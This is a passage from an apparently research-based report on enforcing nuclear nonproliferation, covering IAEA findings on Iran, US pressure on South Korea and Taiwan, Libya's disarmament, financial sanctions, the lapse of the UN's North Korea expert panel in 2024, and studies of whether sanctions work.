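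The Council added no sanctions for 27 months between resolutions 1803 and 1929, while Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew from less than 100 kilograms to about 2,400. American officials estimated in 2010 that this would be enough for two bombs if Iran enriched it further. In February 2010 Iran had also begun to enrich a small amount to nearly 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

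### Where the time went

The first sanctions came 1,296 days after the Agency's first written report on Iran, or a little over three and a half years.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First report to finding | 6 June 2003 to 24 September 2005 | 841 |
| Finding to referral | 24 September 2005 to 4 February 2006 | 133 |
| Referral to first sanctions | 4 February to 23 December 2006 | 322 |

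Three quarters of that time passed at the IAEA in Vienna, where no state has a veto. The E3's negotiations explain most of the wait, and they could have prolonged it just as easily if the Security Council had decided everything by majority. The prospect of a veto in the Council may also have discouraged some governments from pressing for an earlier referral.

The Board stopped making findings against Iran once the case had reached the Council. In March 2007 Iran told the Agency that it would no longer apply the newer version of Code 3.1, although its safeguards agreement did not let it make this change alone. In September 2009 it disclosed that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, near Qom, and argued that it therefore had not needed to declare the plant sooner. The Board called the late disclosure "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but did not call it non-compliance.

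Less than two years later, the Board found Syria non-compliant for failing to declare a reactor under the same rule. The cases differed in that Iran admitted inspectors to Fordow soon after disclosing it, while Syria kept them from the sites they wanted to see. A new finding against Iran would also have achieved less, because Iran was already under sanctions. According to Hibbs, some in Vienna saw the Syrian resolution as a rehearsal for new findings against North Korea and Iran. The Board did not make another finding against Iran until June 2025.

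## Enforcement outside the Security Council

A state does not need the Security Council's permission to stop selling goods to another state, search a ship in its own port or bar a customer from its banks. Governments have used these powers against nuclear programmes since the 1970s, often before the IAEA's Board had anything to refer to the Council. In 2010 Russia and China removed binding measures against Iran's central bank and oil industry from the Council's last sanctions resolution on Iran. Within two years the United States and the European Union had adopted such measures themselves.

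### Pressure on allies

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. In late 1974 Washington learned that France was negotiating to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) traces the American response through declassified cables. When South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small for weapons, an American official answered that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs.

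By November 1975 South Korea had twice refused to cancel its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. In *Korean Reprocessing*, two senior State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), advised threatening to withhold $249 million in American credits for a power reactor, and perhaps future nuclear cooperation. They did not propose threatening the alliance. They warned that the United States would have less leverage if South Korea could buy elsewhere, so they wanted Canada, which was selling it reactors, to make the same demand. France had already said it would accept a cancellation if the French company recovered its costs.

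South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had delivered a "knockout blow". But South Korea's nuclear ambitions continued, and the United States eventually threatened to rupture the alliance, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) recounts that Chun Doo-hwan, who came to power after Park's assassination in 1979, did not close the weapons institutes until 1982. That same year, South Korean scientists secretly separated the plutonium that came to light in 2004.

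Taiwan took longer. The table draws on the cables in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) and, for 1988, also on Cheung's CNN report, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*.

| Year | What the United States learned | What Taiwan conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French firms | A promise to drop the idea |
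| 1976 | It was secretly trying again | A written pledge to do no reprocessing |
| 1977 | Its main nuclear institute was doing work better suited to bombs than to power | Suspension of its research reactor and closure of a laboratory that could handle plutonium |
| 1978 | A military institute might be enriching uranium | A broader pledge never to develop a nuclear device |
| 1988 | A CIA informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, supplied evidence of a hidden plutonium plant | Dismantling of the plant, shutdown of the reactor, removal of heavy water and used fuel |

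American experts repeatedly inspected Taiwan's laboratories, and a 1978 American law let the president cut off nuclear exports to a state that violated safeguards. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that Washington was treating his government "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Yet each promise Taiwan made before 1988 left some of the work in place or allowed it to resume, and the final shutdown depended on information from a spy.

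The IAEA contributed evidence when its inspectors found that safeguards did not cover one exit from the fuel pond at Taiwan's research reactor, through which someone could have removed fuel unseen. They found no diversion, but the discovery helped persuade the United States to demand the reactor's suspension in 1977. Farley (2019), in *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, notes that the United States never took the matter to an international forum and tried to spare Taiwan public embarrassment. The United States had another reason to avoid the Security Council, because the government in Beijing had held China's seat and veto there since 1971.

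### Supplier rules

The French plant was also an early test of cooperation among exporters. When Washington learned of the sale, suppliers had no common rules for selling the most sensitive equipment. India's nuclear test in May 1974, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, had persuaded several of them that they needed such rules. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union and a reluctant France, began the talks that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By late 1975 they had agreed to show special restraint in selling reprocessing plants.

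Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on lists of nuclear goods and on conditions for selling them, such as IAEA safeguards, a promise of peaceful use and limits on resale. Each government then applies the conditions through export licences under its own law. After the discoveries in Iraq, the members extended the lists to goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, and in 1992 they made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a general condition of supply. They also tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer cannot turn to another member instead.

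The guidelines are not a treaty, and the Group has no penalty for a member that ignores them. They also do nothing about goods made in countries outside the Group. A.Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, exploited this gap by having parts for his black market in centrifuges made in Malaysia, which was not a member.

### Intercepting cargo

In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the shipment continue because it had no legal ground to seize it. Five months later, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members commit to stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods.

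Members of the Initiative promise to use their existing powers to search ships in their own ports and waters and ships flying their own flag. They also promise to consider letting other states board ships flying their flag. The Initiative creates no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. The United States later negotiated boarding agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, where much of the world's merchant fleet is registered.

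The best-known seizure came in October 2003. The *BBC China*, a German-owned container ship, was sailing from Dubai to Libya with thousands of centrifuge parts from Khan's network. The United States, Britain, Germany and Italy arranged for it to divert to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials unloaded five containers labelled "used machine parts". Because the owner cooperated, nobody had to board the ship by force. Officials later disagreed over whether the seizure counted as an operation of the Initiative, because the intelligence work behind it had begun before the Initiative did.

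### Libya's renunciation

Libya had been buying from Khan for years. It told the IAEA that it revived its nuclear work in 1995 and then imported 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, according to the Acronym Institute. It successfully tested one centrifuge in October 2000. It had also acquired documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

According to the Arms Control Association, Libya approached Britain about resolving suspicions over its weapons in March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq. Secret talks followed, but by the autumn Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, appeared to be losing interest. Four days after the diversion of the *BBC China*, American intelligence officers showed their Libyan counterparts photographs of the parts.

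On 19 December Libya renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also agreed to keep only missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or less and to admit international inspectors (Hart and Kile, *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*). American and British teams then helped dismantle the programme in cooperation with the Agency, and Libya began to apply the Additional Protocol before the Protocol was in force.

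The Board still had to deal with the old violations. On 10 March 2004 it found Libya in non-compliance under Article XII.C and asked Mohamed ElBaradei to report this to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while commending Libya for correcting them. Annan (2004) sent the resolution to the Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. In the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004), issued on 22 April, the president took note of the resolution and the Council welcomed Libya's decision to disarm. Libya's breach was far worse than Romania's, but by then sanctions had nothing left to achieve.

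The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to disarm, while Libya said it had acted of its own free will. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* gives more weight to three decades of sanctions, which had held back oil exports and the wider economy, and to Washington's refusal to restore normal relations until Libya disarmed. In *Who “Won” Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock draw attention to secret American talks with Libya that began late in the Clinton administration, well before the invasion.

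The timing suggests that Libya gave up its weapons programme as part of a bargain, not out of sudden fright. Libya contacted Britain seven months before the *BBC China* was seized, so the seizure cannot explain why the talks began, though it probably made further denial pointless. The Council had imposed its own sanctions on Libya over the bombing of airliners, and it lifted them in September 2003. In December, Gaddafi still wanted relief from American sanctions, which the Council could not grant. The bargain acquired a bad reputation among governments in a similar position after NATO air power helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011. North Korea cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

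### A small bank in Macau

A 2001 U.S. law lets the Treasury Department designate a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and bar U.S. banks from holding accounts for it. Foreign banks rely on these accounts, called correspondent accounts, to make payments in dollars. In September 2005 the Treasury designated Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, accused it of helping North Korea launder money, and proposed barring U.S. banks from holding correspondent accounts for it.

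The proposal alone caused a run on the bank. Macau's government replaced the managers, and the authorities froze 50 North Korean accounts containing $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. In December FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, warned American banks that North Korea might be looking for banking services elsewhere. The sum was small, but banks now had to weigh North Korean business against their access to dollars.

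*Treasury Briefs North Korea on U.S. Financial System Protections* (2006) records that American officials told the North Koreans this was bank regulation, not a sanction on their country. North Korea stayed away from the six-country nuclear talks for more than a year and tested a bomb during that time. In February 2007 it accepted a new nuclear agreement in which Washington promised to settle the dispute over the accounts within a month (The Washington Times, 2007).

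The Treasury made its ban final that March, which ended its investigation and left Macau free to release the money. But other banks were afraid to handle the transfer, and North Korea did not receive its funds until June, through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank. The episode gave the United States something to trade in the negotiations, although it had not prevented the nuclear test.

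### Iran's oil and its banks

The 2012 measures against Iran applied the same threat to a much larger economy. Under a law President Obama signed on 31 December 2011, foreign banks could lose their American accounts if they handled significant business with Iran's central bank, through which buyers paid for Iranian oil. Such penalties on firms in other countries are called secondary sanctions. A country could protect its banks by significantly reducing its purchases, but it had to satisfy Washington again every 180 days. Big customers such as China and India could therefore keep buying Iranian oil as long as they continued to reduce the amount.

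From February 2013, the United States required buyers of Iranian oil to keep their payments in accounts in their own countries. Iran could use the money mainly for trade with the country that held it. By then Iran was selling less oil, and it could not freely spend the proceeds.

The European Union imposed its own sanctions in parallel. In January 2012 it banned new contracts for Iranian oil and let existing ones run until 1 July. It also barred European companies from insuring Iranian oil shipments, which affected Asian buyers too, because European firms insured most of the world's tankers. In March it ordered SWIFT, the Belgian-based network through which banks send one another payment instructions, to stop serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. SWIFT disconnected about 30 banks. A bank can still make international payments without SWIFT, but more slowly and at greater cost.

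Russia and China could not veto the measures Western governments took on their own, as the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group critical of broad sanctions, pointed out when the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Council again in 2026. But the preamble to Security Council resolution 1929 had noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, and Western governments used this to present their measures as an extension of the Council's.

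### The Agency's own penalties

The IAEA has rarely used the penalties in its Statute. In June 1994 the Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea but let medical projects continue. In March 2007 it froze or restricted 22 of the 55 projects that involved Iran. The 2007 decision was hardly independent, because resolution 1737 had already limited the help the Agency could give Iran. Neither country changed course, and the Board did not recommend suspending either one's membership rights.

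The members of the treaty banning chemical weapons went further in April 2021 by suspending Syria's right to vote and hold office. Their inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had found that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and Syria had missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons. Russia and China had vetoed Security Council sanctions over earlier attacks, but no member has a veto under the treaty, and the suspension passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

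The IAEA's members could impose a similar suspension, which would need the same two-thirds majority in the General Conference. The benefit would be modest. Suspending Syria put a large majority on record against it, but President Bashar al-Assad's government still had not fully disclosed its weapons when it fell in December 2024.

### Who can use these tools

The measures that hurt their targets most depended on something the targets could not easily get elsewhere. Taiwan and South Korea needed American protection, and Iran's customers needed dollars and European insurance. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, doubted that the Taiwanese success would carry over to Iran, because Washington had no security relationship with Tehran to threaten. Financial sanctions partly made up for this, but only a state or bloc at the centre of world finance can impose them, and the IAEA has no market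 access or military protection to withhold.

Even a powerful state usually needs others to cooperate, though military strikes need fewer partners. The pressure on South Korea worked because France and Canada did not undercut it, and the 2012 sanctions on Iran would have been much weaker if Europe had kept buying Iranian oil. Monitoring can also move outside the Council if states cooperate. In 2024, 11 states formed their own team to track violations of the North Korea sanctions.

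### Legality and selectivity

South Korea had a good legal case in 1975. It had joined the NPT that April, the French plant would have been under IAEA safeguards, and the treaty does not forbid reprocessing. Some of Habib and Lord's colleagues asked how far Washington could legitimately press a treaty member over a small plant consistent with peaceful use. But refusing credits or reactor sales is normally lawful, even if unfriendly, and the State Department did not propose to break existing fuel contracts. Washington could therefore defend its methods, but only as enforcement of its own policy, not of the treaty.

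Secondary sanctions are harder to defend because they punish companies for trade that their own governments allow. The European Union took this view in 1996, when it forbade its companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The United States replies that it is only deciding who may use American banks, but a bank that cannot survive without dollars has little choice but to comply.

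These measures also offer few safeguards for those they hit by mistake. Banco Delta Asia's owner, Stanley Au, petitioned the Treasury to withdraw its ban after what he described as almost 19 months of efforts to meet its concerns. An audit for Macau's government had found no evidence that the bank facilitated money laundering. But *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* reports that the bank had bought 9.2 tonnes of North Korean gold in three years and served a North Korean bank that Washington linked to arms sales. These admissions justified suspicion but did not prove the Treasury's wider charges. The United States lifted the ban only in 2020, after settling a lawsuit, according to NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*.

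Enforcement outside the Security Council can be selective. South Korean officials asked why Washington was singling them out when Japan was buying a much larger French plant. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). He meant that a South Korean bomb programme could provoke the country's neighbours. That was a sensible reason to worry more about South Korea, but the NPT's rules do not depend on a country's location. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made a more awkward exception by exempting India, which had built the bomb outside the treaty, from its demand for safeguards on all nuclear material.

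Defenders of US pressure can reply that the Council is selective too, since each permanent member can protect its friends, and that stopping some programmes is better than stopping none. The results in Taiwan and South Korea give them a strong case. But the states that escaped pressure were often those that Washington could not influence or did not want to, and the Council's favouritism does not make that fairer.

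## North Korea sanctions and the end of their expert panel, 2006 to 2024

The Security Council eventually went much further against North Korea than it did against Iran. Russia and China kept binding limits on Iran's oil industry out of the Council's resolutions, yet in 2017 they voted to cap North Korea's oil imports and ban most of its exports. The Council took eleven years and ten sanctions resolutions to get that far, and in that time North Korea carried out six nuclear tests.

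### From weapons to the whole economy

The Council adopted resolution 1718 on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and barred other states from trading with it in tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. It also banned sales of luxury goods, a measure aimed at the leadership. After a second test in 2009, resolution 1874 extended the embargo to all North Korean arms exports and to all its arms imports except small arms, which resolution 2270 added in March 2016.

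Resolution 2270 also began to restrict ordinary trade. It banned exports of coal, North Korea's main source of foreign currency, but exempted sales that supported civilian livelihoods. China kept buying on a large scale under this exemption, so the Council replaced it with a fixed cap in November 2016.

| Trade | First firm limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coal exports | 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million a year, whichever came first (resolution 2321, November 2016) | Complete ban (resolution 2371, August 2017) |
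| Refined oil imports | 2 million barrels a year from 2018 (resolution 2375, September 2017) | 500,000 barrels a year (resolution 2397, December 2017) |
| Crude oil imports | Each supplier's total for the previous 12 months (resolution 2375) | 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons a year (resolution 2397) |
| Textile exports | Complete ban (resolution 2375) | Unchanged |
| Workers abroad | Work permits frozen at their existing number (resolution 2371) | No new permits (resolution 2375), then all workers to go home by December 2019 (resolution 2397) |

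The United States had proposed a full oil ban in September 2017 (BOE Report, 2017), but the compromise mainly restricted refined fuel. The Inquirer's *UN Security Council imposes new sanctions on North Korea* reports that, by an American count, North Korea imported 4.5 million barrels of refined fuel in 2016. The December cap was nearly 90 percent lower. The cap on crude required almost no cut, because North Korea was already importing about 4 million barrels a year.

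Both caps depend on suppliers to report their own deliveries. Suppliers must report crude oil deliveries every 90 days, according to a United Nations summary of resolution 2397.

### The Committee and its panel

The 1718 Committee, named after the first sanctions resolution, consists of all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus, so any member can block it from adding a name to the sanctions list or acting on a breach. In July 2018 the United States asked the Committee to declare that North Korea had already exceeded the refined oil cap and to halt deliveries for the rest of the year. Russia and China held up the request by asking for more details.

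Resolution 1874 gave the Committee a panel of experts. The UN Secretary-General appointed the panel's eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In practice he chose one each from the five permanent members, Japan and South Korea, and one from another country.

The experts could not search a ship or force a bank to answer questions. They wrote to governments and companies, examined cargo that states had seized, and compared ships' tracking signals with satellite images. They also relied on what governments chose to tell them. Even so, they found a great deal:

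- North Korean financial agents were working in at least five countries "with seeming impunity", the UN Panel of Experts (2019) reported.
- North Korea exceeded the refined oil cap every year from 2018.
- More than 100,000 North Koreans were still working in about 40 countries in early 2024, four years after the deadline for sending them home.

The second and third findings appear in *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 states that took up the panel's work after it ended. The Team counts 20 panel reports between 2010 and 2024.

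The panel also tried to reach consensus on its reports, which could be published only with the Committee's approval. In 2011 China blocked the official publication of a report on North Korea's missile trade with Iran, though the text leaked. In 2018 Russia held up a report that described alleged violations by Russians. The panel then changed the text, and the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused it of giving in to Russian pressure.

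In the 2024 negotiations, China tried to make this kind of obstruction a formal right by proposing that the Committee endorse each panel report before the Council received it. Some panel members had also questioned whether the panel could report on individual missile launches. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes both disputes in *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

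### The double veto of May 2022

North Korea paused its longest-range missile tests in 2018, the year its leader, Kim Jong Un, first met President Donald Trump, and resumed them in 2022. Resolution 2397 had committed the Council to further restrict oil exports to North Korea if it launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one on 25 May 2022, along with two other ballistic missiles, and the United States put a new resolution to a vote the next day.

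The draft would have cut the oil that states could supply to North Korea by 25 percent, banned tobacco sales to the country and extended the ban on missile tests to cruise missiles. It would also have sanctioned the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korean intelligence and to the theft of more than $600 million in cryptocurrency that March. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed it. The vote was the Council's first split over North Korea since it began punishing the country in 2006, according to the German broadcaster DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

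China and Russia argued that more sanctions would not reduce tensions and would hurt civilians. Other members also worried about civilians and objected to the first American draft, which would have cut oil by 50 percent, but they voted for the text after Washington halved the cut. China and Russia had bargained this way over Iran but did not do so here. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022), they apparently stayed away from the last round of talks, and they asked for a statement by the Council's president without circulating a text. They also promoted their own 2021 draft, which would have eased the sanctions.

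The vetoes triggered a rule the General Assembly had adopted a month earlier, which requires it to debate any veto within ten working days. The Assembly can question a permanent member in the debate but cannot overturn its vote.

### Russia buys North Korean weapons

In September 2023, a year and a half into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia began importing North Korean ammunition, which was prohibited by the arms embargo Russia had helped to adopt.

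The weapons travelled by rail at first. Russian cargo ships later carried most of the shells, while trains and military aircraft carried the missiles. One of the states in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team put the deliveries for 2024 at up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds, in 49 voyages, and at least 100 ballistic missiles. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. It counted fewer kinds of ammunition but over a longer period, so the government figure is best read as an upper limit.

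The evidence for the missiles is stronger because investigators handled the wreckage. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January 2024. It identified the missile as North Korean from its steering parts, the pattern of bolts around the igniter and Korean characters on some components. Three members of the UN panel travelled to Ukraine that April and reached the same conclusion.

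Russia had vetoed the panel's renewal before their visit. The panel had described the arms shipments, and several of the Russian ships involved, in its report of 7 March 2024.

### The veto of March 2024

The panel's mandate ran for about a year at a time, and the Council had renewed it unanimously for 14 years. The sanctions had no end date, but in negotiations in early 2024 Russia proposed that they too should expire unless the Council renewed them every year.

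That change would have let Russia end the sanctions alone by vetoing their annual renewal. Because the sanctions were open-ended, any permanent member could block their lifting, as with the embargo on Iraq.

Most members rejected the idea. The United States offered other concessions in its draft: the panel's midterm report would become confidential, the Committee would report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, and the Council would declare itself ready to review the sanctions by April 2025. On 28 March, thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

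The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the reasons Russia's ambassador gave. He called the sanctions "detached from reality" and said they had burdened ordinary North Koreans without achieving their aims or encouraging dialogue. He accused the panel of serving the West by reprinting biased information, analysing newspaper headlines and assessing poor-quality photographs. China supported a yearly review and said sanctions should not be "set in stone".

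The American delegate replied that Russia wanted to silence the panel because it had begun to report Russia's violations. The South Korean delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The Maltese delegate argued that the Council should keep any debate about the sanctions separate from the renewal of an independent panel.

The timing of the veto, three weeks after the panel's report on the arms shipments, supports the American explanation. South Korea's delegate said Russia had made the panel's renewal conditional on an expiry date for the sanctions, which suggests that Russia would have accepted the panel in exchange for that date, despite its complaints about the panel's methods. Russia's point about the sanctions' poor results was more serious, but closing the panel neither improved those results nor helped North Korean civilians.

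### Binding sanctions without a monitor

The panel closed on 30 April 2024. All ten resolutions remain in force and bind every UN member, including Russia. The Committee also still exists and receives the suppliers' oil reports.

Those reports show how little the Committee can learn without investigators. For 2024, two countries declared refined oil deliveries totaling about 60 percent of the annual cap. The Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October that year. They estimated that the tankers collected more than a million barrels, over twice what the resolution allows from all suppliers combined.

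The Committee has weakened in other ways. It had no chair until May in 2025, and as of August 2026 it had none for that year, because Council members could not agree on how to divide such posts, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia and China have also blocked Council statements on North Korea's missile launches. The other members can still call public meetings, as they did in April 2026, because a permanent member cannot veto them.

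### The eleven-state replacement

Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team on 16 October 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team had published three reports by September 2026, each on one subject, whereas the UN panel had reported twice a year on the sanctions as a whole.

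The first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade with Russia. The second, that October, covered hacking and the North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, the Team found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) notes that the US State Department later raised the total for the year to more than $2 billion. The specialist website 38 North, in *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), rated the October report among the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber operations.

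The third report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. North Korea takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers, Russia has 15,000 to 30,000, and all other countries together have about a thousand. Some build military drones in Russian factories, and Russia gives others student visas to hide that they are workers.

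These wide ranges show how uncertain the count is. Press reports that gave the figure as about 100,000 used only the top of the range.

Before publication, the Team warned 35 countries that it would name them and invited them to respond. It could not require them to, because it acts for eleven governments and not for the Council. Its evidence comes from those governments and from open sources. Its first report attributes many of the main findings to a single unnamed "participating state", and outsiders often cannot check such claims.

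Because the Team works outside the UN, no Russian or Chinese expert can delay or soften its reports. But the panel included a Russian expert even when it named Russian ships, while the Team's reports come only from the United States and its allies, which makes them easier for other governments to ignore. Security Council Report wrote that some Council members appear to think the Team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, and suggested that it admit more countries and explain better how it works.

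The eleven governments seem to accept that the Team is second best to the panel. In September 2026, their *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the FCDO, urged the Council to restore the panel with its old strength and structure. North Korea called the Team's work illegal and its own overseas labour programme a legitimate exchange between states (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, 2026).

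The reports have led to some penalties. In late October 2026, the eleven states and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's hacking and its workers abroad, according to *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (The Korea Times, 2026). Other countries don't have to apply these sanctions. The Committee would need the consent of Russia and China to add the same people and companies to the UN list, which every member must enforce.

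## Whether UN sanctions changed what states did

North Korea tested six nuclear devices while the Security Council's sanctions on it grew from an arms embargo into a ban on most of its exports. If the only purpose of sanctions is to change a government's policy, these failed. Scholars of UN sanctions recognise two other aims, and the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) defines all three:

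- **Coercion** means getting the target to do what a Council resolution demands, wholly or in part. Iran would have had to suspend enrichment, and North Korea to give up its weapons.
- **Constraint** means denying the target the money, knowledge or materials it needs for a forbidden activity, so that the work takes longer or costs more. A programme can keep growing under successful constraint, provided that it would have grown faster without it.
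- **Signalling** means making clear that the target has broken an international norm. Success would show in how other governments treat the target, or in their reluctance to copy it.

Sue Eckert, one of the Consortium's leaders, told the US Senate that the sanctions on Iran and North Korea were mainly meant to constrain (Eckert (2016), in *Statement for the Record*). This is a plausible account of what diplomats expected, but it also gives defenders of sanctions an easier standard to meet than the resolutions themselves, which ordered both countries to stop.

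### How often UN sanctions succeeded

The Consortium brought together more than fifty scholars and officials under Eckert, Thomas Biersteker and others. They divided each country's sanctions into episodes, meaning periods in which the measures, their purpose and the context stayed much the same. The final database covers 23 sets of country sanctions between 1991 and 2014, split into 63 episodes, according to the Graduate Institute's *Targeted Sanctions*. For each aim, the researchers judged how far the Council had achieved it and how much the UN's measures had contributed.

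The final results appear in Biersteker and van Bergeijk's chapter in *How and when do sanctions work?* They are noticeably lower than the preliminary results from 2012.

| Aim | Effective, preliminary count (56 episodes) | Effective, final count (63 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 13% | 10% |
| Constraint | 42% | 27% |
| Signalling | 43% | 27% |

The seven extra episodes cannot explain the drop, because even if constraint had failed in all of them, its success rate would have fallen only to about 37 percent. The researchers must also have changed how they classified or judged earlier episodes. They acknowledged in 2012 that such databases rest on thousands of "semi-subjective judgments". The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, since coercion came well behind the other two aims in both counts.

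These averages are a poor guide to nuclear cases. Most of the episodes concern armed conflict, many of them African civil wars. Only 11 percent, or about seven episodes, concern nonproliferation, all involving Iran or North Korea. The ratings also cover effectiveness only up to 1 January 2014, 19 days before Iran's interim nuclear deal took effect and years before the Council banned most North Korean exports in 2017.

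Biersteker and van Bergeijk also used an older database, from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which covers almost 200 cases and includes sanctions imposed by single states. Sanctions succeeded in about a third of all the cases, and in almost half of those where trade with the sanctioning country had been worth more than a tenth of the target's economy. About 40 percent of the successes came in the first year, while about 60 percent of the failures lasted more than three years.

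Biersteker and van Bergeijk take this last pattern as evidence that targets adapt by finding new customers and making goods they used to import. Adaptation surely explains part of the pattern, but governments lift sanctions that have succeeded and keep those that have not, so failures would tend to last longer even if no target adapted.

### The states that never started

Any count of sanctions leaves out the governments that gave in before sanctions were imposed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller based his argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) on this omission. He concluded that since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one, and so helped to reduce the number of new programmes.

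Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions dissuades eight. The other two go ahead because they trade little with the countries making the threat, or want the bomb badly enough to endure sanctions, and both defy the sanctions once they are imposed. A scholar who counts only imposed sanctions will record two failures in two cases, although the threat worked on the other eight governments. This selection effect means that Iran and North Korea are among the hardest cases, not typical ones.

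Miller later applied the same reasoning to civilian nuclear power. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he found that states with nuclear energy programmes have been no more likely than others to seek weapons. This is partly because such programmes attract monitoring and give states more to lose from sanctions. In 1975, for example, Washington could threaten to withhold credits for South Korea's power reactor.

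Other specialists have largely accepted this. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on Miller's 2018 book in which Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions convincing. But nobody can observe a bomb programme that a government decided not to start. In the same decades most states joined the NPT, suppliers tightened their rules and the Cold War ended, and each of these could also have reduced the number of new programmes.

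Miller's finding is stronger evidence for the effect of US sanctions than for that of UN sanctions. The decline he describes began in the late 1970s, but apart from the embargo on Iraq, the Security Council imposed no sanctions over a nuclear programme until 2006. UN sanctions therefore cannot have created the deterrent, though they may have reinforced it since 2006 by showing that Russia and China could also vote to punish a proliferator.

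### Separating the UN's share

UN sanctions almost never operate alone. In the Consortium's first count, regional or national sanctions preceded or supplemented the UN's in 82 percent of episodes. More than 90 percent of episodes also involved negotiations, and 55 percent involved military force. Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar quoted in the World Economic Forum's *The UN has more sanctions in place than ever* (2016), found very few clear successes for sanctions, except sometimes in combination with other factors.

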